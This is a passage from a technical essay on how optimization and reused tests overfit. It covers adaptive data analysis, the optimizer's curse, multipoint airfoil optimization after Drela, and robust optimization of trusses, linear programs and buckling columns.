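An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), works out how much data such reuse requires. It considers an analyst who asks m questions, each about an average such as an error rate, and wants every answer to be right within a fixed tolerance. The table leaves out constants and, in the third row, a logarithmic factor.

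| How the analyst asks | How the data needed grow with m |
|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | log m |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, which are exact averages of the data | m |
| Questions depend on earlier answers, which have random noise added | √m |
| Questions come in r rounds, with a suitable way of answering | r log m |

Exact answers are risky because an analyst can use them to reconstruct nearly the whole data set, then ask a question for which that data set happens to be misleading. Adding noise makes each answer slightly less accurate but hides the individual data points. The technique comes from *differential privacy*, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. Another method needs an amount of data that grows only with powers of log m, but its running time is exponential in the number of attributes. Under standard cryptographic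 assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² such questions from n data points. All these formulas grow at least as fast as 1/τ² for a tolerance of τ, so they suit percentage scores better than failure rates near 1 in 1,000.

The 2015 paper describes a practical procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a question, and the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within its threshold of 4 percentage points. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of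 the attributes were related to the label. The simulations used lower settings than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that k bits of feedback multiply the risk of a misleading result by at most 2^k, a rule that applies directly to engineering tests. With e = 0.001, each bit therefore adds 693 required tests, the same as doubling the number of candidates. Feedback adds far fewer tests when unwelcome answers are rare. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the held-out results and loses access after the third unwelcome answer. There are about 167 million possible sequences of answers, so the final design needs about 22,000 tests. With 1,000 unrestricted answers, it would need about 696,000.

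In machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, participants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one fixed test set, and the organizers rank the final entries on unused data. According to Dwork and colleagues, comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the reused test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that limits the feedback participants get from their scores and stays accurate even when they adapt to it. One person can get around part of this limit by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

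*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) describes a mechanism for reusing data that charges for each question and spends the money on new data. Someone who asks M questions without basing any of them on earlier answers pays an amount that grows with log M, while someone who might be choosing questions based on earlier answers pays an amount that grows with √M.

### The optimizer's curse

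Many searches rank designs by a numerical score, such as efficiency, and keep the highest. The winner is then usually overrated, by the regressional mechanism, even if the candidates' scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by that much. The expected shortfall is 1.54 with ten options, and the same calculation gives about 4.9 for a million.

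The general proof compares option A, which has the highest estimate, with option B, which is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because B was not chosen using the estimates, so A's error averages zero or more.

Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values of three options are −1, 0 and 1, the best has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gives 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. With gaps of 2 between the true values, the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

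The Bayesian remedy is to pull each score towards what was plausible before the test. Suppose the true scores of the candidates are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 3, and the test adds an error with standard deviation 4. The measured scores then have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, of which only 9/25, or 36%, comes from real differences. The best estimate of a candidate's true score is

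50 + 0.36 × (measured score − 50)

The best of ten candidates will measure about 57.7 on average, and its true score will be about 52.8. The best of a million will measure about 74.3, and its true score will be about 58.8. The larger search finds a better design, but its measured score is more than 15 points too high. Smith and Winkler prove that choosing by the corrected scores removes the expected disappointment.

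The correction doesn't change the ranking of candidates if all were tested equally precisely, but it can if some were tested more. Suppose one candidate scored 58 in the ordinary test and another scored 56 in a test four times as long, with an error of only 2. Their corrected scores are 52.9 and 54.2, so the second is the better choice.

Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions, which someone must first obtain. A large search partly supplies them, because subtracting the known test error from the spread of its scores shows how much the candidates really differ. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that a paper he co-wrote a year after theirs took much the same approach. But the correction assumes the same error distribution for every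 candidate, including the winner, so it would not have exposed the evolved circuits that scored well by picking up radio signals.

### How far to trust the number of tests

The union bound assumes the worst case, so it often gives a higher number of tests than necessary. In the example where 10,000 of the million candidates never fail, about 7,540 tests reduce the chance of picking a bad one to 5%, less than half of the 16,803 in the table. This smaller number is enough only if the engineers know that good designs are fairly common and pick at random from those that pass, because a search that takes the cheapest passing design may find the bad ones first.

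Fewer tests are also enough when candidates fail together. If the million designs form 100 families, and all the designs in a family fail in exactly the same conditions, they count as only 100 candidates and 7,598 tests are enough. The optimizer's curse also shrinks when the errors in the estimates are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, selection adds no bias. But designs that look alike may fail in different conditions, so a tester would have to know where they fail to group them correctly.

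Engineers who have a favourite design can also divide the 5% risk unevenly, assigning half to the favourite and sharing the rest among the other million. The favourite then needs only 3,688 tests, while any other winner needs 17,496. The calculation is valid only if they name the favourite before testing.

N is often harder to determine. A gradient search adjusts many variables slightly at each step to improve the score, so there is no list of candidates to count. In a 1989 paper, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues replaced the count with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension for infinite families of designs. In engineering terms, this is the largest number of conditions for which the available designs can produce every possible combination of passes and failures. It is difficult to calculate for a real product, and counting the design variables is a simpler substitute.

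Even when a search has a definite list of candidates, N can have more than one plausible value. Thompson's evolutionary search ran about 250,000 trials, and using that number as N would give 15,418 tests for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But different test results would have led the search to different circuits, so N could instead count all 2^1,800 possible configurations, which raises the number of tests to about 1.25 million.

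A human design tradition has a similar problem. An engineer may draw only one design, but with features that survived in the industry because earlier products with them passed the same standard test. Nobody knows how many alternatives were discarded, but the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so it is practical to guess high. Raising the guess from a million to a billion adds about 6,900 tests. Guessing high helps much less if designers have been seeing detailed results from the same test conditions for years, because the number of designs they could have reached may then be astronomically large.

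As with a design fixed in advance, the most important assumption is that the tests and real use share one distribution of conditions. Kearns and Vazirani state this at the outset, and *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes the setting of these results as noiseless samples drawn independently from an identical distribution. More tests can make up for some noise. If the test equipment misses a random tenth of all failures, engineers need about a ninth more tests. But if it always misses one kind of failure, extra tests don't help, and a search can settle on designs that fail in that way.

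The same applies to conditions that the tests never include. Suppose that temperatures above 40 °C make up 1% of real use but none of the tests, and that a device needs cooling fins to work in that heat. The fins make no difference to whether a design passes the tests, so a search for the lightest design that passes will remove them. The chosen design will fail on at least 1 demand in 100, ten times the tolerated rate, whether it has passed 16,803 tests or 16 billion.

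## Matching test conditions to the freedom of the design

The bounds on the number of tests assume that engineers draw the test conditions at random from the operational profile. Engineers rarely do this in optimization when each evaluation takes a long time. A program that shapes a wing may need minutes or hours to calculate the drag of one candidate in one condition, so engineers pick a few conditions and have the program minimize the average drag over those. The program can then find shapes that have low drag only in the chosen conditions. The number of conditions needed to prevent this depends on how many variables the program can change, as is well documented in the design of wing sections.

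A wing section, or airfoil, is a wing's front-to-back cross-section. Lift is the force of the air at right angles to the direction of flight, and the *lift coefficient* is the lift divided by the wing area and by half the air density times the speed squared. Drag is the force of the air against the motion, and the *drag coefficient* is the drag divided by the same quantities. The *Mach number* is the flight speed divided by the speed of sound. An aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient when it is heavier or flies more slowly, so both the lift coefficient and the Mach number are operating conditions.

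### One, two and six lift values

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve a wing section he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. His program changed the shape by adding waves to its surface. The height of each wave was a design variable, and more waves allowed finer detail. With 40 variables and no limits on the shape, the program produced a very thin wing whose surfaces crossed near the rear edge. Drela therefore fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and rear edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch nose-down.

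Drela first minimized an airfoil's drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 degrees of freedom. The drag at 1.25 fell with each increase until extra variables made little difference. Drela gives the total reduction as 13%, although the drag coefficients in his text imply 16% and are ten times those on his graph. When he calculated the drag over the whole range of lift, he found a saving only in a band around 1.25. That band narrowed almost to nothing as the degrees of freedom increased, which made the airfoil worse for practical use.

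The cause was a small bump on the surface. On a slow wing, the smooth flow near the front can separate from the surface, turn turbulent and reattach further back. This encloses a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble, and the mixing where the flow reattaches causes drag. The program had shaped the bump to fill the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the flow separated from the bump and formed an even larger bubble. At higher lift, the flow turned turbulent ahead of the bump, friction rose quickly, and the wing soon stalled.

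Drela next minimized a weighted average of the drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, the two ends of the expected range. The new section had two bumps, one for each sampled value, and drag was low at those values and higher between them. It was still worse than the original section, though by less than before.

For the last low-speed run, Drela used six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, slightly beyond the expected range, and about 90 degrees of freedom. The program produced six bumps. Most of them lay below the separated flow and just touched it where it turned turbulent, so that it could reattach with little mixing. Midway between the sampled values, there was no bump in the right place and the drag rose again, though much less than in the earlier runs. Over the lower part of the range, the section seemed slightly better than the original. Drela comments that even the most experienced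 aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six bumps.

### One, two and four Mach numbers

Airliners cruise at transonic speeds, where the air over the top of the wing exceeds the speed of sound and usually slows through a shock wave, which causes drag. Drela started from a well-known transonic wing section, the RAE 2822, at Mach 0.74. He first fixed its thickness at one point. The program cut the drag by 40% but thinned most of the region that holds the wing's main structure. This limit had much the same weakness as measuring drag in one condition. He replaced it with a limit on the average strain across the whole structural region.

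With the new limit and 40 degrees of freedom, the drag coefficient at Mach 0.74 fell 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared. Most of the improvement was again near the sampled condition. A slight bump halfway along the upper surface slowed the air gradually at Mach 0.74, but at higher Mach numbers the air sped up as it passed the bump and then formed a strong shock. The flatter surface ahead of the bump produced a strong shock at lower Mach numbers, where the drag was considerably higher than before.

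Some of this is unavoidable for any shock-free wing section. *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2017) reports that the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz proved that a transonic section without a shock will develop one if the Mach number changes slightly. The paper also quotes Harris, who observed that allowing a weak shock on NASA's supercritical wing sections reduces the off-design penalty. A program that minimizes drag at one Mach number doesn't account for that benefit, so its objective doesn't favor keeping the weak shock.

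Sampling Mach 0.68 and 0.74 gave two bumps, one at the foot of the shock for each Mach number, and no improvement above 0.74. Drela then sampled 0.68, 0.71, 0.74 and 0.76, with the most weight on the highest. The result appeared to be an attractive improvement on the original over the range, apart from a thin rear edge, a hollow underneath and a stronger tendency to pitch nose-down. It still had four bumps, but they were so slight that they showed up only in a plot of the pressure waves, not in the outline.

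These experiments were calculations on two starting shapes, without wind-tunnel tests of the new sections. But the same pattern appeared in two different kinds of flow, and it grew stronger as Drela added variables and weaker as he added conditions. He therefore proposed that the number of sampled conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design variables to keep the shape smooth. More variables allow finer surface detail, so the conditions must be closer together to prevent the program from tailoring that detail to individual conditions.

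### A proof of the minimum number

*Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* (Li, Huyse and Padula, 2001) turned this proposal into a theorem. Suppose the design has m free variables, and the optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of the drag in r sampled conditions, with positive weights w₁, …, wᵣ. For each sampled condition i, the gradient gᵢ lists the rates at which drag in that condition changes with each of the m variables. The proof has five steps.

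1. At the optimum, no small change of shape lowers the weighted sum to first order, so w₁g₁ + … + wᵣgᵣ = 0.
2. Any one of the gradients is therefore a combination of the other r − 1, and together the gradients span at most r − 1 dimensions.
3. If r is no larger than m, then r − 1 is smaller than m, so there is some change of shape v that is perpendicular to every gradient.
4. If engineers change the shape by a small amount t in the direction v, the drag in each sampled condition changes only by an amount proportional to t².
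5. Take any unsampled condition in which the gradient is not perpendicular to v. The drag there changes in proportion to t, and it falls if t has the right sign. For a small enough t, this gain exceeds all the losses in the sampled conditions.

An invented example has two variables, a and b, and a condition c between 0 and 1. Let the drag be

1 + (a − c)² + (b − c²)²

If the optimizer samples c = 0 and c = 1 with equal weights, it chooses a = b = 0.5. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 increases the drag in each sampled condition by only 0.0002, but reduces the drag at c = 0.5 by 0.0048. The opposite change also adds 0.0002 in each sampled condition, but increases the drag at c = 0.5 by 0.0052. These designs have nearly the same drag in the sampled conditions, so rounding errors or the choice of starting shape could determine which one the optimizer returns.

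Avoiding this problem takes at least m + 1 conditions. If their gradients span all m dimensions, every small change of shape increases the drag, to first order, in at least one sampled condition, and the optimizer can balance that increase against any improvement in other conditions. The candidate-count bound also grows in proportion to m, because m variables with B settings each give B^m candidates, whose logarithm is m ln B.

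The theorem gives a necessary number of conditions, not a sufficient one. Even with m + 1 conditions, the gradients may fail to span all the dimensions, or the conditions may be badly placed. The theorem shows that with fewer conditions, someone could improve the design in an unsampled condition with almost no loss of performance in the sampled ones. That improvement may be too small to matter, so having fewer conditions doesn't necessarily make the design bad.

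### Where to put the conditions

A function that the mathematician Carl Runge studied shows how much spacing matters. Suppose a controller receives an input x between −1 and 1 and should output 1/(1 + 25x²), which is 1 at x = 0 and about 0.04 at either end. Engineers build it as a polynomial of degree 10, which has 11 adjustable coefficients, and tune the coefficients on 11 equally spaced inputs. The polynomial can match the correct output exactly at all 11 inputs, so the controller passes every test. But near x = 0.94, between the last two test inputs, it outputs 1.96 instead of 0.04.

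*Chebyshev points* are more crowded towards the ends of the range. For 11 inputs, they are

x = cos((2k − 1)π/22), for k = 1 to 11

| Coefficients and test inputs | Largest error, equal spacing | Largest error, Chebyshev points |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.92 | 0.11 |
| 21 | 59.8 | 0.015 |

Moving the 11 test inputs from equal spacing to Chebyshev points reduces the largest error by a factor of about 18. Increasing the number of inputs and coefficients together makes the controller much better if the inputs are Chebyshev points, but much worse if they are equally spaced.

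The same function shows that m + 1 conditions may not be enough. If engineers tune the 11 coefficients on 12 equally spaced inputs, the polynomial still matches the function at every one, because the function is symmetric. The largest error is 0.56, again near the ends.

Chebyshev points suit polynomials, but there is no general rule for choosing the conditions at which to test a wing. Drela found that the best conditions to sample are not apparent in advance. From limited experience, he recommends sampling somewhat beyond the expected range, as he did with the six lift coefficients. This is a simple precaution against poor performance at the ends of the range, but the optimizer then does less to improve performance at conditions that matter more. The weights are also hard to choose, since Drela found no way to estimate them without prior experience. In his run with two lift coefficients,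 he had to give the higher one twice the weight to avoid sacrificing too much performance there.

### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is to sample more conditions. The computing required is proportional to their number, because the program has to calculate the flow for each condition every time it evaluates a shape. In *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Padula and Li optimized an airfoil section with 20 variables using 21 Mach numbers, the theorem's minimum, and again using four. Using 21 took about five times as much computing per step, but after 50 steps the two drag curves were very similar.

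One reason may be that, at each step, the program made the smallest change of shape predicted to give a set improvement, which discourages fine detail that contributes little. It also stopped after 50 steps. In earlier work by Li and colleagues, the drag curve from an optimization with four fixed Mach numbers still had no dips at step 25, and they appeared only in the last few steps. Stopping early can therefore prevent some of the overfitting, but it also gives up part of the improvement, and engineers have to decide when to stop.

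Li and colleagues propose the *profile method*, which samples only a few conditions but looks for changes that reduce drag by about the same percentage in all of them. It adjusts the weights before each step and stops when it can no longer find such a change. Another method, which they credit to Huyse and Lewis, moves the sampled Mach numbers at random before every step, much like giving each repaired version of a program fresh tests, so that a bump tailored to one Mach number soon stops helping.

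They compared the methods on a standard symmetric section with 20 variables, over Mach numbers from 0.7 to 0.8. The table shows how much each method reduced drag at 24 evenly spaced Mach numbers.

| Method | Mach numbers sampled at a time | Smallest reduction | Largest reduction | Reduction in average drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions and weights | 4 | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Conditions moved at every step | 4 | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
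| Profile method | 3 | 5.1% | 82.9% | 70.2% |
| Profile method | 4 | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Profile method | 8 | 4.1% | 82.6% | 67.9% |

The profile method gave smooth sections that hardly depended on the number of conditions. But the fixed-condition design had lower drag throughout the range, even though its drag curve dipped at the four sampled Mach numbers. The profile method had stopped at a shape where no small change reduced drag at every condition, although a larger change would have led to a better shape. Dips in the drag curve are a sign that a design is fitted to its test conditions, but that design may still be better than one without dips.

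Moving the test conditions gave the best average and removed the dips, but it requires a few extra flow calculations, and engineers cannot easily predict how it will converge. When Padula and Li compared fixed and random Mach numbers within their method, they found little difference after 30 steps. The reductions in these studies are larger than engineers should expect in practice, because the starting section was a poor choice for these speeds and the flow model did not include friction, which would have mattered for any bump designed around a separation bubble.

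Engineers can instead give the optimizer fewer variables. This saves computation, but it may exclude the best designs, and the right number is hard to know in advance. A polynomial of degree 4, for example, has only five coefficients. Its least-squares fit to Runge's function at the 11 equally spaced inputs has a largest error of 0.34, compared with 1.92 for degree 10. But that error is now in the middle, where the controller outputs 0.66 instead of 1 because the polynomial is too simple to reproduce the peak.

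A limit on surface curvature has a similar effect, ruling out small bumps while allowing large changes in the overall shape. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, suggest a measure of "wiggliness" that sums the squared differences in slope between neighbouring shape variables. As a rule of thumb, they limit it to four times the value for the starting section. Such a limit takes little computation, but to use it, engineers must know that sharp detail is undesirable. Drela points out that it effectively reduces the number of free variables, with the same risk of excluding a good design.

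Poole and colleagues changed the objective instead. Using 12 variables, they first minimized drag at Mach 0.75 alone, which cut it by 95%, and then at Mach 0.73 and 0.75 together, which cut it by 93% and 95%, respectively. Both designs performed poorly when the Mach number changed and the aircraft's weight stayed the same. They then maximized a measure of range, the Mach number times lift divided by drag, letting the program vary both the Mach number and the shape. This takes about as much computation as optimizing for a single condition. The resulting sections had less drag than the starting section at every Mach number in the sweep.

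This worked only because the objective also included *induced drag*, the extra drag a real wing produces when it generates lift. All four designs they calculated were shock-free without the induced-drag term but kept a shock when the term was large enough, which made them less sensitive to the Mach number. The method therefore depends on engineers knowing which trade-off the simpler objective left out.

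### Later practice

Published designs often use fewer conditions than the theorem requires. The aerodynamic design optimization discussion group, which sets common test problems for the field, proposes weighted averages over three and nine conditions, according to *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025). Engineers have optimized the Common Research Model, a standard airliner wing, with 720 shape variables. A tutorial for DAFoam, an aerodynamic optimization program, moves 20 control points to minimize drag at three lift coefficients, though constraints on symmetry, thickness and volume limit how freely the points can move. A version of one problem in *ShapeBench* (2026), a set of benchmark problems, still uses weighted sums over prescribed conditions.

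A small number of conditions can work. In *NeuralFoil*, Sharpe and Hansman reran Drela's problem with six lift coefficients and 18 shape variables. They analyzed the designs with a neural network trained on 7.5 million results from XFoil, a widely used program for calculating the flow around wing sections. The optimization took about seven seconds on a laptop and produced a section close to Drela's 1987 original in shape and drag. It did not produce six bumps, probably because 18 broad shape changes cannot represent such fine detail as Drela's 90 waves could.

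Sharpe and Hansman checked the result with XFoil, which would reveal any neural network errors that the optimizer had exploited, but not errors the network had learned from XFoil. Their airfoil also had a slight hollow underneath, as an earlier one of Drela's did. On the real aircraft, the thin plastic covering would have lifted off the frame there. Adding more lift coefficients would not have corrected this, because the calculations did not include the covering.

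Optimizing for one more condition can strongly affect how a design performs. In *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of a Truss-Braced-Wing Aircraft* (2022), a design optimized for two conditions still performed undesirably away from them, while a design optimized for three performed very well. Both matched the single-condition design in cruise, so engineers who checked only cruise would not have noticed the difference.

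An average is also the wrong measure for some conditions. A wing must not stall during a slow approach, but it doesn't need to be especially efficient there. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* (Buckley, Zhou and Zingg, 2010) includes such off-design conditions as separate design points, each with its own constraints, so the optimizer cannot offset a failure on approach with lower drag in cruise. These constraints protect the wing only in the conditions that designers thought to include.

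Covering a range becomes much harder when several conditions vary at once. The *ShapeBench* problem varies the angle of the wing to the airflow, the Mach number and the Reynolds number, which depends on the wing's size and speed and on the properties of the air. Ten values of each give 1,000 combinations to test. Padula and Li suggest holding the least important quantities constant, or using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of samples over the range of every quantity. They expect these approaches to work if the uncertain quantities are not correlated.

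Whatever the method, engineers can check the finished design in many more conditions than they used to optimize it. Optimizing at four Mach numbers over 50 steps takes 200 drag calculations. Using 24 Mach numbers at every step would take 1,200, but checking only the final design at 24 adds 24 to the original 200. Drela used such a sweep to expose the bumps' effects. If a sweep shows a peak in the drag, engineers can add that condition and optimize again. They then need to run the next sweep at new values between the sampled ones, because an optimizer with enough freedom may have moved the peak.

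## Checking which safety margins the optimization has used

A sweep through many operating conditions shows how a design would perform if the factory built exactly the calculated shape and the data behind the calculation were exact. Older designs could often tolerate small errors in the shape or the data because their parts were stronger than necessary. An optimizer tends to remove that spare strength, including any that the engineers never measured.

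### Why an optimum has no slack

A *constraint* is a requirement that a design must meet, such as a minimum strength, and *slack* is the amount by which the design exceeds it. If a design has slack in every constraint, the optimizer can change any variable slightly, in either direction, without breaking a requirement. Unless the score is flat at that point, one of these changes improves the score, so the design was not the best available. The optimizer continues until a constraint stops it. Engineers call a constraint with no slack left *active*.

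Some optima have slack in every constraint because the score eventually gets worse as a variable grows. This cannot happen in a *linear program*, where the score and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. From any point inside the boundary, some direction improves the score, so the optimum lies on the boundary. It is usually at a corner, where at least as many constraints are active as there are variables, counting the limits on individual variables.

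For example, suppose a bracket has to carry 10 kilonewtons (kN). The strengths of individual brackets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 kN, and the mass is proportional to the average strength. If the engineers require an average strength of at least 10 kN, the lightest acceptable design has an average of exactly 10 kN, and half the brackets break. The table shows the effect of adding a margin to the required average. Its last column is for a product with ten such brackets whose strengths vary independently.

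| Margin, in standard deviations | Extra mass | Brackets that break | Products with at least one broken bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.13% | 1.3% |

A person drawing the bracket by hand would probably have rounded up to the next plate thickness in stock, adding a margin that no requirement mentioned. An optimizer that can choose any thickness does not round up, so its design lacks that margin.

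Optimization also gives up strength that no constraint protects. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) describes the design of a truss, a frame of thin bars that meet at joints. The optimizer arranged a fixed weight of bars on a 9 × 9 grid of possible joints to minimize the truss's *compliance*, a measure of how much it gives way, under one particular load. In the finished truss, a stray load one hundredth the size of the intended one produced 17 times as much compliance. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so the truss was about 170,000 times as flexible under the stray load as under the intended one.

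Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then optimized the truss for the intended load together with stray loads up to a tenth as large. The new truss is only about 0.2% more compliant under the intended load. Across the whole set of loads, its compliance is at most 1.003 times the original truss's compliance under the intended load, while the original's reaches more than 3,360 times that value. The first optimization had therefore removed nearly all the stiffness in some directions to make the truss about 0.2% stiffer under the intended load.

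### Optimal solutions with slightly wrong data

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured how common such fragility is among 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection for testing optimization software. They treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equations as exact. The other coefficients, such as 8.598819, probably described real devices or processes and were unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits. They changed these at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original optimum still met the constraints.

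In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimum broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required value. In 6 of those 13, the violation exceeded 100%, and in the worst, PILOT4, it reached 210,000% (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

For example, one of PILOT4's constraints requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4, and at the optimum the sum equals that value. The sum consists of a positive term of about 104,958 and negative terms that total about −104,935. If every coefficient in the negative terms is wrong by 0.1% in the unfavourable direction, the sum falls by 104.9, or about 450% of the required value. (The 2002 paper gives this percentage for errors of 0.01%, but the correct figure is 0.1%.) With random errors of up to 0.1%, the optimum broke the constraint half the time, as the bracket with no margin does, and in 18% of cases the sum fell short by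 more than 150% of the required value.

Large terms that nearly cancel also explain a fragile antenna in lecture slides from Georgia Tech. The antenna had ten elements, and the optimizer chose how strongly to drive each one so that the combined signal would point upwards. With the exact settings, 85% of the energy went in the intended direction. With random errors of up to 0.01% in the ten settings, the average was 16%. The sizes of the errors in the slides imply that, in some direction, the magnitudes of the elements' separate contributions added up to more than 170,000, while the combined signal was only about 1.

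These errors were made in building the antenna, while those in PILOT4 were in the data. The slides show that both kinds affect a linear constraint in the same way. If a builder sets a variable 1% too high, the result is the same as if the variable were right and its coefficients were 1% too high. Engineers can therefore check for both in one calculation.

The remedy in all these studies is *robust optimization*. Engineers specify a set of possible data, require every constraint to hold for all the data in the set, and optimize the worst-case score. For the NETLIB problems, protection against errors of 0.1% worsened the score by less than 1% in every case. The antenna's score worsened more. Its calculated signal without errors was 39% further from the target, but with errors of up to 1%, about 72% of the energy still went in the intended direction. The guarantee holds only for errors within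 the chosen set.

The NETLIB result is less alarming than PILOT4 alone suggests, because 77 of the 90 optima did not break any constraint by more than half. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also had to guess from the coefficients' appearance which ones were uncertain. Their test assumes users fix every variable before learning the true data, but someone running a factory from such a plan could often adjust it, unlike the builder of a truss.

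### Two buckling loads at once

Imperfections left out of the original calculation can weaken thin structures. A slender column under too much compression *buckles*, or suddenly bends sideways. In a column made of thin plates or bars, the whole column can buckle, or individual parts can buckle while the column stays straight. Each kind of buckling happens at its own load, and the lower load determines the strength of a perfect column. An optimizer with a fixed amount of material can raise the lower load by reducing the higher one, so it tends to bring the two together.

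According to Byskov (2004), in *Mode Interaction in Structures*, W. T. Koiter, who wrote a thesis on the stability of elastic structures at Delft in 1945, was the first to develop a general method for calculating how sensitive such structures are to imperfections. A classic later study, *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members* (van der Neut, 1969), analyzes a model column of two flat plates joined by webs. The plates can buckle, or the column can buckle as a whole. Neither alone makes the column sensitive to imperfections, because the plates can take additional load after they buckle, and a column that buckles as a whole continues to carry about the same load. But at certain ratios of the two buckling loads, the interaction between the two kinds of buckling makes a slightly imperfect column much weaker.

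A slide titled *buckling of perfect and imperfect configurations that exhibit modal interaction* describes how an imperfect column fails. The column starts to bend as soon as it carries any load. The bending adds to the compression on one side, so the skin there buckles early and becomes less stiff. The column then bends more easily, and the process continues until it fails.

Thompson and Hunt analyzed a simpler case, a truss column, which has long chords made of short bars. The calculation below uses the assumptions that Byskov attributes to them: the column is straight overall, but each bar has a slight bow. Let P_G be the load at which the whole column would buckle if its bars were straight, and let P_L be the load at which the bars would buckle. A bowed bar gives way more than a straight one because the load bends it further as well as compressing it. Under a load P on the column, its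 stiffness against any additional load is only a fraction of a straight bar's:

1 / (1 + s/(1 − P/P_L)³), where s = ½ × (bow / radius of gyration)²

The radius of gyration measures how far the bar's material lies from its axis. The column buckles when P equals P_G times this fraction.

Suppose the bars are about 1 metre long, with a radius of gyration of 10 millimetres and a bow of 1 millimetre, so s is 0.005. Moving the chords further apart raises P_G, but if the diagonal braces keep the same angle, it also lengthens the bars between joints, which lowers P_L in the same proportion. The table gives all loads as multiples of the load at which P_G and P_L are equal.

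| Whole column buckles (P_G) | Bars buckle (P_L) | Strength with straight bars | Strength with bars bowed by 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

An optimizer that assumes straight bars moves from the design with P_G = 0.80 to the one with P_G = 1.00 and calculates a 25% gain in strength. With bowed bars, the gain is about 1%, so the optimizer has used up the margin against buckling of the bars for almost no added strength. Making the bars straighter recovers strength only slowly, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the bow. A bow of a tenth of a millimetre still reduces the strength by 8% when the two loads coincide.

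Even so, the design with coinciding loads is only about 2% weaker than the strongest design in this family, which has a P_G of about 0.9. Byskov also notes that the "naive" design may still be the best. The main danger is relying on its calculated strength. If the column has to carry a load of 0.9, it will collapse, even though its calculated strength is 11% higher than that load.

The calculation probably exaggerates the loss. Byskov points out that the early analyses ignored that real chords continue through the joints, and his own calculations for truss columns showed less sensitivity to imperfections. He also reports that Sridharan later found that an early study of stiffened panels overestimated the effect by omitting a stabilizing term. Van der Neut's column can even be insensitive to imperfections at some ratios of the buckling loads. But large losses do occur in practice. A lattice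 dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical buckling load for a perfect dome.

### Systems tuned to expected disturbances

In the late 1990s, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed that this kind of fragility is a general property of systems that design or evolution has tuned for high performance. They called it *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. Such systems are efficient and withstand the disturbances their designers planned for, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. Carlson and Doyle also argued that the sizes of failures in these systems follow a *power law*, which makes very large failures much more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

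Their standard example is a forest in which a designer leaves some land empty as firebreaks, to save as many trees as possible on average. Sparks land in each place with a known probability, and each spark burns all the trees connected to where it lands.

In a small invented example of the trade-off, a forest of 100 hectares has two halves, and 99% of fires start in the western half. The designer can build 11 firebreaks, which divide the forest into 12 blocks, and each fire burns exactly one block. Blocks within a half are the same size.

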